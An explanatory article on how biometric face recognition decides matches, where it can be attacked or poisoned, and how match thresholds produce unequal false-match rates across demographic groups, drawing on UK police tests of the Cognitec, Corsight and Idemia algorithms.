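# How biometric identification systems fail through design errors, poisoned data and attacks on matching

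## How a biometric system decides who someone is

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, usually by face, fingerprints, iris or voice, and less often by hand shape or the way they sign. People unlock phones with it, border gates compare travellers with their passports, and police forces compare photographs of suspects with databases of people they have dealt with before. A password must match exactly, but two biometric samples from the same person always differ. Photographs of one face vary in light, angle and age, and prints of one finger vary with how hard the finger pressed. A biometric system therefore measures how alike two samples are and uses a rule to turn that measurement into a yes or a no.

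Before a biometric system can recognise someone, it must enrol them by creating and storing a template, the numerical record it compares with new samples. The system can make this comparison in two ways. Verification (1:1) checks one claimed identity, as when a gate compares a traveller with their passport. Identification (1:N) searches a whole database of N templates, often for someone who has not claimed an identity.

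### From the camera to a list of numbers

Suppose a woman applies for a driving licence at a kiosk, and the licensing office wants to know whether she already holds one under another name. The kiosk photographs her, and software compares the photograph with every face on file. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of complete face recognition systems, describes the steps such software usually follows. A neural network called the detector finds the face and returns a box around it and the coordinates of a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates and scales the face to put those landmarks in standard positions, so the next stage gets nearly the same input whether the head was tilted or upright.

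The next step is liveness detection, also called antispoofing, which tests whether the sample comes from a live person and not from a photo, a replay or a mask. In this pipeline a separate network runs the test, and the system stops processing any face that fails.

A face that passes goes to the feature extractor, the neural network that turns a sample into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, 512 in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues studied. The extractor computes embeddings so that those of one person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. If the woman's application succeeds, the office keeps her embedding as her template.

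The developer almost certainly had no photograph of her when training the extractor. The network learns from large collections of other people's faces, labelled by identity, and acquires a general ability to separate differences between people from differences in lighting or pose. An office can therefore enrol anyone without new training, but a flaw introduced in training also affects people whose pictures the developer never used. Such a flaw also tends to persist. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a report from the US standards institute that tests the algorithms of most commercial developers, customers rarely retrain the software on their own data, and installed software stays fixed until the next upgrade.

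### The score and the threshold

The matcher now compares the new embedding with the stored templates. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings if one pictures each as an arrow from a common starting point. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The cosine similarity of two face vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each face is represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

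The match threshold is the similarity score at or above which the system treats two samples as the same person. Scores are not probabilities. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), their scale depends on the developer and often on the software version. Some products score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. A threshold chosen for one product is therefore meaningless for another.

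A biometric system can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when samples from two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two samples from the same person score below it. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Scores for the two kinds of comparison overlap because some strangers look alike and some people look unlike their own old photographs, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, and lowering it does the reverse. A better extractor can reduce both rates at once.

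The choice of threshold depends on whom each error affects and how. At an aircraft gate, in one of NIST's examples, a false non-match means that staff check a paper boarding pass. When a stadium checks its crowd against a watchlist, nearly everyone is absent from the list, and a false match affects a bystander. Some British police forces use a threshold of 0.6 for live cameras. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2026 that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and put the false positive rate at 0.0003%. That rate makes sense only as a share of all the faces that passed the cameras. The ten errors are about 0.5% of the alerts, which is the more useful figure to an officer about to stop someone.

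Searches have their own error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right record, and one minus the TPIR is the miss rate. NIST prefers to publish the miss rate because a fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks small but doubles the number of misses. Studies differ in what they count as a false positive. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, also counts wrong matches for people who are in the database, which NIST leaves out of its FPIR.

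The office's staff see a candidate list, whose length depends on how they have configured the system. In an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. A search for someone who is not in the database still returns a full list of other people, so NIST puts the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of such a search at 100%. With a threshold, the system returns only candidates whose scores reach it, and usually there are none. In NIST's example, a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and its reviewers can handle ten cases an hour. The office would aim for an FPIR of 0.024, or 240 false alarms a day, which is as many as the reviewers can handle working around the clock.

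A human reviewer then compares the photographs and decides whether they show the same person, different people, or too little to tell. Reviewers make mistakes too, and they don't see photographs that score below the threshold, so they can't correct the system if it scores the woman's earlier licence too low. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, counts the errors of police searches after an examiner has picked a lead, so its false positives include the examiner's mistakes.

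### Why a large database is harder

Checking one claim gives a stranger one chance of a false match, and searching a database gives N chances. If each comparison falsely matches with probability FMR, it correctly fails with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them correctly fail with probability (1 − FMR)^N, and what remains is the probability of at least one false match:

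FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At an FMR of one in ten million, the FPIR is about 1.8% with 180,000 records on file and about 85% with 19 million. In the larger database, a search for someone who is not on file returns 1.9 false matches on average. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, and at that size the formula gives an FPIR of 81%.

N × FMR approximates FPIR well when the result is small, but with 19 million records and an FMR of one in ten million it gives 1.9, which is too large to be a probability. Solving the full formula for N gives the largest database that a chosen FPIR allows, roughly ln(1/(1 − FPIR)) / FMR. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses a bound of this form to estimate how many identities a system can hold when an attacker tries to match any of them. At the same FMR, an office that accepts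 one false alarm per hundred searches can hold about 100,000 records. To hold 19 million, it would need an FMR of about one in 1.9 billion.

Such rates are attainable. NIST ran 331,201 searches of 12 million mugshots for people who were not among them, almost 4 trillion comparisons, and calculated that an FPIR of 0.25% there corresponds to an FMR of about one in 5 billion. A threshold that strict also rejects some correct matches. Measurements reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) show that the highest scores between strangers rise as more people enrol, while the scores of genuine pairs hardly change, so the gap between them narrows.

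The formula assumes independent comparisons, but all N comparisons in a search share the same searched photograph. If that photograph resembles many people, false matches cluster in that search. For the same average FMR, fewer searches then return a false match than the formula predicts, but those that do return more candidates. Some software adjusts scores to the rest of the database or searches a prebuilt graph of templates instead of making N separate comparisons, and NIST notes that false positives in some of these systems barely increase with N. The FMR also differs between groups of people, as a 2025 test of an algorithm that UK police use for database searches found for Black and Asian faces.

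Dependence also affects how precisely testers can measure the FMR. They usually compare everyone in a test set with everyone else, so 10,000 people yield about 50 million pairs, and at an FMR of one in ten million they should expect five false matches. But the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in thousands of them. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) shows that the pairs can carry as little information as 5,000 independent comparisons, half the number of people, or nearly as much as 50 million. The amount depends on the data, so testers have to measure it.

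### Where someone can corrupt the chain

An FMR describes strangers who are not trying. Adler (2007) calls them "zero-effort" attackers, and the rate is no guide to what a prepared attacker can do. Ratha, Connell and Bolle, then working on fingerprint authentication, gave an early map of the places where such an attacker could act. The eight points in Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, follow the chain:

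1. Present a fake biometric to the sensor.
2. Replay an old recording in place of the live signal.
3. Override the feature extractor so that it puts out features the attacker chose.
4. Replace the features on their way to the matcher.
5. Corrupt the matcher so that it produces false scores.
6. Alter the templates in the database.
7. Change a template on its way from the database to the matcher.
8. Override the final decision.

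A year later, Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002) extended the list to eleven in *Biometrics 101*, adding the enrolment process, the link on the enrolment side of the database, and the application the biometric protects. They judged a system to be "only as secure as its enrollment database". An operator who colludes with an attacker can enrol an invented or stolen identity, and every later comparison will then work correctly but rely on a false record.

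Neither list includes the data the system learns from. Modern extractors depend on that data far more than the fingerprint software of 2001 did, which gives attackers another target. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a system learns from so that it later misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Poisoning can plant a backdoor or simply make a model worse for some people. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by supplying a finished model to a customer who never sees the training data. Any network in the chain can contain a backdoor, and Le Roux and colleagues found that a single backdoored network can be enough to compromise the whole system.

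Template poisoning means corrupting one person's stored template while leaving the model unchanged. An adversarial example is an input altered at the time of use so that an untampered model misreads it. The differences matter most for repairs. Taking a new photograph of the victim replaces a poisoned template but doesn't remove a backdoor, because the same extractor computes the new template. After an adversarial example, there may be nothing to restore in the database or the model, but the model is still vulnerable.

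### Accident or attack, and where it entered

Most failures can be classified by whether someone caused them on purpose and whether they arose during training, enrolment, a template update (any later change to the stored record, authorised or not), or use.

| Entered at | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Too few pictures of some groups | Poisoned data, a backdoor |
| Enrolment | A poor photograph, a photograph filed under the wrong name | A false identity, a morph |
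| Template update | A stranger's photograph replaces the right one after a false match | An impostor gradually shifts the template, an intruder edits the database |
| Use | A threshold too low for the size of the database, a twin | A mask, an adversarial example, an overridden decision |

A morph is an image blended from two people's faces that can match both of them. It belongs under enrolment because its effect depends on an office accepting it as somebody's reference photograph. An attack included by Le Roux and colleagues belongs there for the same reason. An insider enrols while wearing a pattern that makes a clean extractor produce a misleading embedding, and accomplices wearing the same pattern later match the insider's record. The pattern works as an adversarial example, but the lasting damage is done at enrolment.

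An accidental error can be harder to classify. Suppose the kiosk's camera was out of focus when the woman applied for her licence. Nobody noticed, the office stored the template, and over the following years the system flags several strangers as possible duplicates of her. Because the alarms appear at use, a clerk who sees only them might blame the threshold. The error also resembles template poisoning, since one record is bad and the model is sound. Under the two questions, it is accidental and entered at enrolment. If a new photograph of the woman stops the alarms, that is good evidence for this classification.

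How often this happens is less certain. Bolle and colleagues wrote that people with poor-quality enrolments raise both false rejections and false acceptances. *Peepers & Pixels* reports that strong blur in the searched photograph, rather than the enrolled one, can also raise the FPIR. NIST says more cautiously that poor photographs may increase or reduce false matches depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully characterised the effect. With a different extractor, the woman's blurred template might match no one, not even her, and a second licence in another name would go through unnoticed.

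The classification would change if blurred templates throughout the database were matching strangers. The fault would then lie in training, because the extractor would be placing blurred faces near one another whoever they belonged to. Taking new photographs would hide this fault without fixing it. The same blurred picture can also lead to other failures. NIST warns against keeping the latest successful photograph as the new reference where the match might be false. A system that does so could overwrite the woman's template with a stranger's face, which would be an accident at template update. A stranger who discovers that he matches her record and starts to use it commits a deliberate attack at use, even though nobody created the weakness on purpose.

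Intent is the harder of the two questions to answer, because the template could look exactly the same if the woman had smeared the lens herself. An investigator would need the original photograph, the name of whoever approved it, and the other pictures the kiosk took that day.

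## Thresholds that give some groups more false matches

A biometric system can produce more false matches for some groups than for others even when nobody attacks it, its records are sound, and its camera, software and templates all work normally. The size of the difference depends on the match threshold. The clearest evidence comes from tests that a government laboratory ran at several thresholds on the software UK police use to search their national database.

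### Is one threshold neutral?

If the licensing office applies one threshold to every applicant, it might defend this as neutral, arguing that the software applies the same rule to everyone and that a given score is equally strong evidence whoever is in the photographs. On that view, everyone would run the same risk of a false match. If the risks differed anyway, the office could blame the extractor rather than the official who set the threshold.

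A single threshold applies the same rule to everyone, since the software compares one number with another and ignores sex and ethnicity. But a high score is good evidence of identity only because strangers rarely reach it. If strangers in one group reach 0.8 more often than strangers in other groups, a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of identity for members of that group. This can happen when the feature extractor was trained on too few faces from the group and represents them as too similar.

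A small difference between groups is enough to cause trouble. Take two groups, A and B, in which scores between strangers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let the mean in B be half a standard deviation higher. The groups would be hard to tell apart from ordinary scores: a random pair of strangers from B outscores a random pair from A only 64% of the time. Now set a threshold t standard deviations above the mean of A. It lies only t − 0.5 standard deviations above the mean of B, so the false match rates (FMRs) are

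FMR in A = 1 − Φ(t)

FMR in B = 1 − Φ(t − 0.5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean.

| Threshold t | FMR in A | FMR in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 160 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 294,000 | 11.9 |

Both groups' false match rates fall as the threshold rises, but A's falls faster. At t standard deviations above the mean of A, the curve for B is e^(0.5t − 0.125) times as high as the curve for A, and this ratio grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every further standard deviation. The absolute gap between the false match rates shrinks, however. At a threshold of 4, group B has about 20 more false matches than A in every 100,000 comparisons, and at 5 it has 0.3 more. The stricter threshold therefore looks less fair by the ratio of the rates but better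 by the number of people affected. The count is the better guide to harm, while the ratio shows how the remaining errors are divided between the groups.

Searching a large database can hide the ratio between the groups' false match rates. Suppose each person's photograph is compared with those of 100,000 strangers from their own group. If the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 4 is 96% in A and practically 100% in B. At a threshold of 5, it is 2.8% in A and 29% in B. An official who looked only at the lower threshold would see almost equally bad results for both groups.

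The extractor is only partly to blame for group B's extra false matches. In the example, it causes the half-standard-deviation gap between the groups' scores, but the threshold determines how many people that gap affects. At a threshold of 3, group B has 486 more false matches than group A per 100,000 comparisons, and at a threshold of 5 it has 0.3 more. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between those outcomes, even without knowing it. The exact figures are only illustrative, because real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean.

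### The test of the police algorithm

The Police National Database lets every UK force search custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it holds about 19 million of them, and police run about 25,000 face searches a month, mostly with stills from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, gives the results of a test that the Home Office commissioned.

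The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of these, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 168 as white. Each posed for custody-style photographs and for pictures taken with a phone and a digital camera, and all but one also took selfies. The laboratory put one custody-style photograph of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people. These real images, known as fillers, included roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups.

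The laboratory then ran 3,513 mated searches, for volunteers whose record was in the database. It also ran 3,914 non-mated searches, for which it had removed the volunteer's own record, so every candidate was a mistake. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right record first in 3,510 of the mated searches and second in two, and could not process the photograph in the remaining one. To count false positives as well, the laboratory measured both kinds of search at five thresholds. The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for everyone and the FPIR by group.

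| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

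Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the FPIR for Black women from zero to almost one search in ten. For Black men at 0.8 it was 0.4%, so the overall figure for Black volunteers does not show the large difference between the sexes. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

As in the worked example, the ratio rises with the threshold. The FPIR for Black volunteers was about 4 times the white rate at 0.7, 10 times at 0.75 and nearly 140 times at 0.8. The last ratio is very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for every false positive. The rate for Black women rests on 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The white rate is still clearly much lower than the other two.

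At strict thresholds, the groups differ in missed matches instead of false ones. With a threshold of 0.9, nobody had a false positive, but the algorithm found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. For Black men, the figure was 83.0%.

The test was easier than police work. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and police often search with much worse images. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one tested. If comparisons were independent, an overall FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images would rise to about 94% with 19 million. Because false positives cluster, the true figure would be lower, but the laboratory did not test at that size.

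A false positive in these searches harms someone with a custody record, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV still. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the face in the search, so who is at risk also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results for a mix of searches that matches the profile of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates when all six groups were searched equally often, but 9% with the arrest profile. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is right for head counts, but Black women are more overrepresented with the arrest profile, because they make up only about 1% of those arrests. White men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the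 wrong candidates.

### When the laboratory calls a system equitable

The National Physical Laboratory set out three conditions for an equitable system: performance does not vary between demographic groups, any variation is not statistically significant, or any variation is inconsequential for the people affected at the settings actually used. Its companion report on another algorithm, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), joins the conditions with "or", so meeting any one is enough.

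A system can meet the no-variation condition by being strict enough, as Cognitec's did for false positives at a threshold of 0.9. The statistical significance condition is more troubling, because a test with few errors can rarely show a significant difference. At 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to assess. Almost any algorithm would have passed a test with 40 volunteers. The third condition is the most relevant to the people in the database, but nobody can apply it without knowing what threshold police use and what officers do with a candidate.

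The laboratory reported which differences were significant but gave no overall verdict on the Cognitec algorithm. It warned that using a threshold makes wrong candidates rarer for every group but increases the imbalance between groups among those that remain.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that draws on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision.

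The stricter setting lasted only weeks, though sources differ on when it was reversed. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of a police inspectorate report from November 2026, says the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

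The Home Office received draft findings of potential bias in March 2024, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), published by the ICO, the data protection regulator, and dated 5 December 2025, the deputy information commissioner wrote that her office had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

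The drop from 56% to 14% shows that the threshold had a large effect, but not how many of the lost leads were genuine. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven genuine matches in every hundred. If police photographs behaved like the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost leads must have been false. If CCTV stills score much lower against the right record, the stricter threshold also removed many genuine matches. The forces' complaints fit both explanations, since a false lead looks like any other until someone checks it. Records of how each lead turned out would show which explanation is right, but Biometric Update reports that the inspectors found forces often lacked the information to judge how well the searches worked.

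The current threshold is not public. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to give it to Wilding and Boffey. In an answer of 25 March 2026, a minister said that one chief constable sets it for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on the choice (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026).

The Home Office's summary gives the algorithm a success rate of over 99% at the police setting when the right person is in the database. The laboratory measured a TPIR of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75, so the police setting in December 2025 was probably about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, the laboratory measured an FPIR of at least 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office said the algorithm wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances".

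Weaker evidence suggests the setting has not become much stricter since. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, well above the 14% under the stricter threshold. The campaign group Big Brother Watch still described the settings as biased in November 2026.

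The algorithm is still Cognitec's version 5.5, which dates from 2020. Cognitec has since reached version 5.9 and says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that in August 2026 the Home Office and the NPCC were still telling the regulator that they planned to replace the algorithm. The November inspection also described the replacement, from the French company Idemia, as still to come, and recommended a national system by December 2027.

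### Two studies of the Essex system

Essex Police used live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight, with cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. The force last deployed the cameras on 26 August 2025 and then paused, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. It had commissioned two studies, both published in March 2026, and attributed the pause to one that indicated a potential bias in how often the system correctly identified people.

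In the Cambridge University study, the system correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, concluded that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be recognised if he is Black. This unfairness differs from that in the national database because the people affected really are on the list.

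The second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), used video of the same 401 volunteers, who had each walked about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. The laboratory ran the video through the software with a watchlist of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, the highest and lowest rates of the six groups. The laboratory found the difference was not statistically significant.

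The two studies therefore found a difference in the same direction, at least for Black men, but differ on whether it exceeds chance. The laboratory's result can't rule out the Cambridge one. At a looser threshold of 40, the laboratory's data showed a significant difference in recognition between ethnic groups, 97.4% for Black volunteers against 94.2% for white. Part of that difference may come from location, because more Black volunteers took part on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the cameras worked best for everyone.

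The laboratory's conclusion about false alerts depended on the settings. By 2026 it had tightened its criteria to require that any significant difference between groups be inconsequential. It judged this partly by police guidance that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people not on the watchlist should trigger an alert. It also scaled its results down to realistic watchlist sizes, reasoning that a list a tenth as long gives a tenth as many false alerts.

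| Threshold | Watchlist | FPIR, Black women | Difference significant? | Laboratory's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 18,000 | 0.083% | No | Equitable |
| 50 | 18,000 | 0.267% | Yes | Not equitable |
| 50 | 1,800 | 0.027% | Yes | Equitable |
| 40 | 1,800 | 0.103% | Yes | Not equitable |

The evidence for equal treatment at a threshold of 55 is weak, mostly because there were so few errors to compare. Only three volunteers triggered false alerts at that threshold, seven alerts in all, and the National Physical Laboratory itself says the numbers are too small to reveal a difference. Two of the three were Black and none was white. At 50, ten volunteers triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups became statistically significant.

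Essex had reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update. The laboratory's estimate of one false alert in 57,000, for a watchlist of 1,800 at a threshold of 55, would imply about seven in that many scans. The force may have used a shorter list or a stricter threshold, or missed some errors. A single error cannot show whether false matches are more common for one group. The force has since revised its procedures and told Computer Weekly that it was confident it could resume.

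### What could narrow the gap

Police could adopt a higher threshold immediately. At 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm found 97.4% of the people who were in the test database, and its FPIR for Black women fell from 9.9% to 1.2%. At 0.9, it produced no false positives but missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A higher threshold is clearly better for people who would otherwise be wrongly listed as suspects. Investigations would lose some correct matches, and the forces' reaction in 2024 suggests that this loss is greater with real photographs than in the laboratory.

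Setting a separate threshold for each group targets the gap in false match rates directly. In the worked example, setting the threshold for B half a standard deviation higher than for A would make the rates identical. The National Physical Laboratory's figures allow a rough check on real faces. At a threshold of 0.8, white volunteers had an FPIR of 0.04% and a TPIR of 98.7%. Asian volunteers at 0.85 had 0.2% and 99.2%, so using 0.85 for them would remove nearly all of the gap, and the system would still find them slightly more often than white volunteers. Black volunteers had 0.6% and 96.8% at 0.85, and zero and 86.9% at 0.9. To bring their false positives down to the white rate, the police would have to accept more missed matches among them.

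Someone would also have to decide which group the unidentified face in a CCTV still belongs to, and a wrong guess would lead to the wrong threshold. A stricter threshold for all Black people would mainly address false positives among Black women, even though Black men would lose the most correct matches. Narrower groups would avoid this, but each would contain fewer test subjects, and a threshold based on 51 men or 60 women is uncertain.

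Score normalisation tries to do the same job without labels. The software first compares the searched photograph with a fixed set of strangers and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores. It then replaces each raw score s with

z = (s − μ) / σ

and applies one threshold to z. If a face scores high against strangers in general, μ is high too and the subtraction cancels the advantage. It also helps with a blurred photograph that resembles everybody. The method depends on who is in the set of strangers. If few of them come from group B, a face from B gets a low μ, because it mostly meets people it does not resemble, and the correction misses the high scores it will get against other members of B. It also lowers genuine scores along with false ones, so it can turn false matches into missed ones. The laboratory's tests compared neither normalised scores nor separate thresholds.

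A better algorithm can avoid much of this trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory ran the Idemia algorithm on the same photographs. Scores for the right person ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. At any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and made no false matches, so no group had more errors than another.

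The differences were also smaller at looser settings. At the threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a ratio of between 3 and 4. The Cognitec algorithm, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller differences between groups. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the best-performing system of March 2025 still produced false positives 358 times as often among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

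The perfect result needs the same caution as the Cognitec figures. The two score ranges are only about 930 points apart, while genuine scores span 15,000 points. A database with a hundred times as many records will raise the highest score for a stranger, and poor CCTV stills will lower the genuine scores, so the ranges may well overlap. Zero false positives among 401 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, counting people rather than searches.

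The police will again have to choose a threshold. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, the minister said that the government had committed £26 million to the new national system and that police would test the algorithm in operation over the following months. The laboratory found that differences between groups return at thresholds above 3,981 and below 3,052. Above 3,981 the algorithm starts to miss people, and at 7,727 it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Below 3,052 it starts to return strangers, and at 2,010 the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. If the stricter settings again return too few leads, forces will have the same reason to ask for a looser one.

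## Training errors that make a model less accurate for some people

Differences in accuracy between groups usually start in the feature extractor, and the threshold determines how many people they affect. Experiments support part of the common explanation, which is that developers train extractors on too many white faces and too few of everyone else's. A model trained without African faces recognises them much less well, but a model trained on equal numbers from every group still makes more errors with some groups than with others. Wrong labels, the training objective, the design of the network and the camera also matter.

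### How a feature extractor learns

The developer starts with a large collection of photographs sorted by person. For each person, the training software keeps a centre, which is a list of numbers the same length as an embedding. The network computes an embedding for a photograph, and the software measures the angle between that embedding and every centre. From these angles it calculates the loss, a number that is low when the embedding is near the centre for the person in the photograph and far from all the others. The software then adjusts the network slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for millions of photographs. After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the network.

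Most current losses add a margin, which makes the task harder than it needs to be. In ArcFace, a widely used version, the loss for one photograph is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle to the right person's centre, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another person j, and the sum runs over all the other people. The scale s is usually 64 and the margin m is usually 0.5 radians, about 29°. Suppose the collection contains only two people, and a photograph lies 60° from its own centre and 80° from the other. Without a margin the loss is practically zero, and the network learns nothing more from that photograph. With the margin, the 60° counts as 89°, the loss rises to 9.6, and training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own centre. A related loss, CosFace, subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

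### Where unintended errors enter

A face recognition network learns only the differences it needs to tell apart the people in its training data. If the data contains 10,000 white men and 20 East Asian women, the network has to find small differences between the men, but it can place all the women in one region and separate them from everybody else by what they have in common. It will later place other East Asian women in the same region, so strangers among them will get high similarity scores. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) found a sign of this in their models, which clustered faces more tightly by race when the faces came from groups missing from the training data.

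If two people share one identity label in the training data, the loss pulls their embeddings together, which makes false matches more likely. If one person has two labels, the loss pushes embeddings of the same face apart, which makes false non-matches more likely. Such errors are hard to avoid because nobody labels millions of faces by hand. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of training sets, describes how CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 photographs, was gathered by semi-automated crawling of the film site IMDb.

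Mixing different people's photographs under one name in the training data seems to harm a face recognition model more than including lookalikes under different names. For *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), volunteers rated how likely it was that all eight photographs in a set showed the same person. Datasets that mixed more people under a single name tended to produce less accurate models, while datasets in which different people looked alike did not. If the labels are worse for one group, the model makes more errors on that group. The labels could easily be worse if a dataset's makers clean it with an older recogniser that already confuses people from the group.

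The loss and the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) can favour common faces even when every label is right. Training minimises the average loss over photographs, so getting the largest group right reduces it most. A single margin for everyone may also be too weak for a group that the network separates poorly. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) proposed a training method that sets separate margins for non-white groups.

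Some errors start with the camera, before any training. According to NIST's current *FRTE Demographics* page, cameras can under-expose dark skin and over-expose fair skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people photographs them at an angle. Either fault can make a system miss genuine matches. Faults in the training photographs leave the network less detail to learn from, and retraining cannot restore detail that the sensor failed to record in later photographs.

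### Gender classification is a different task

Discussions of biased face recognition often cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, but the commercial software it tested guessed a person's gender from one photograph and did not compare faces or identify people. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

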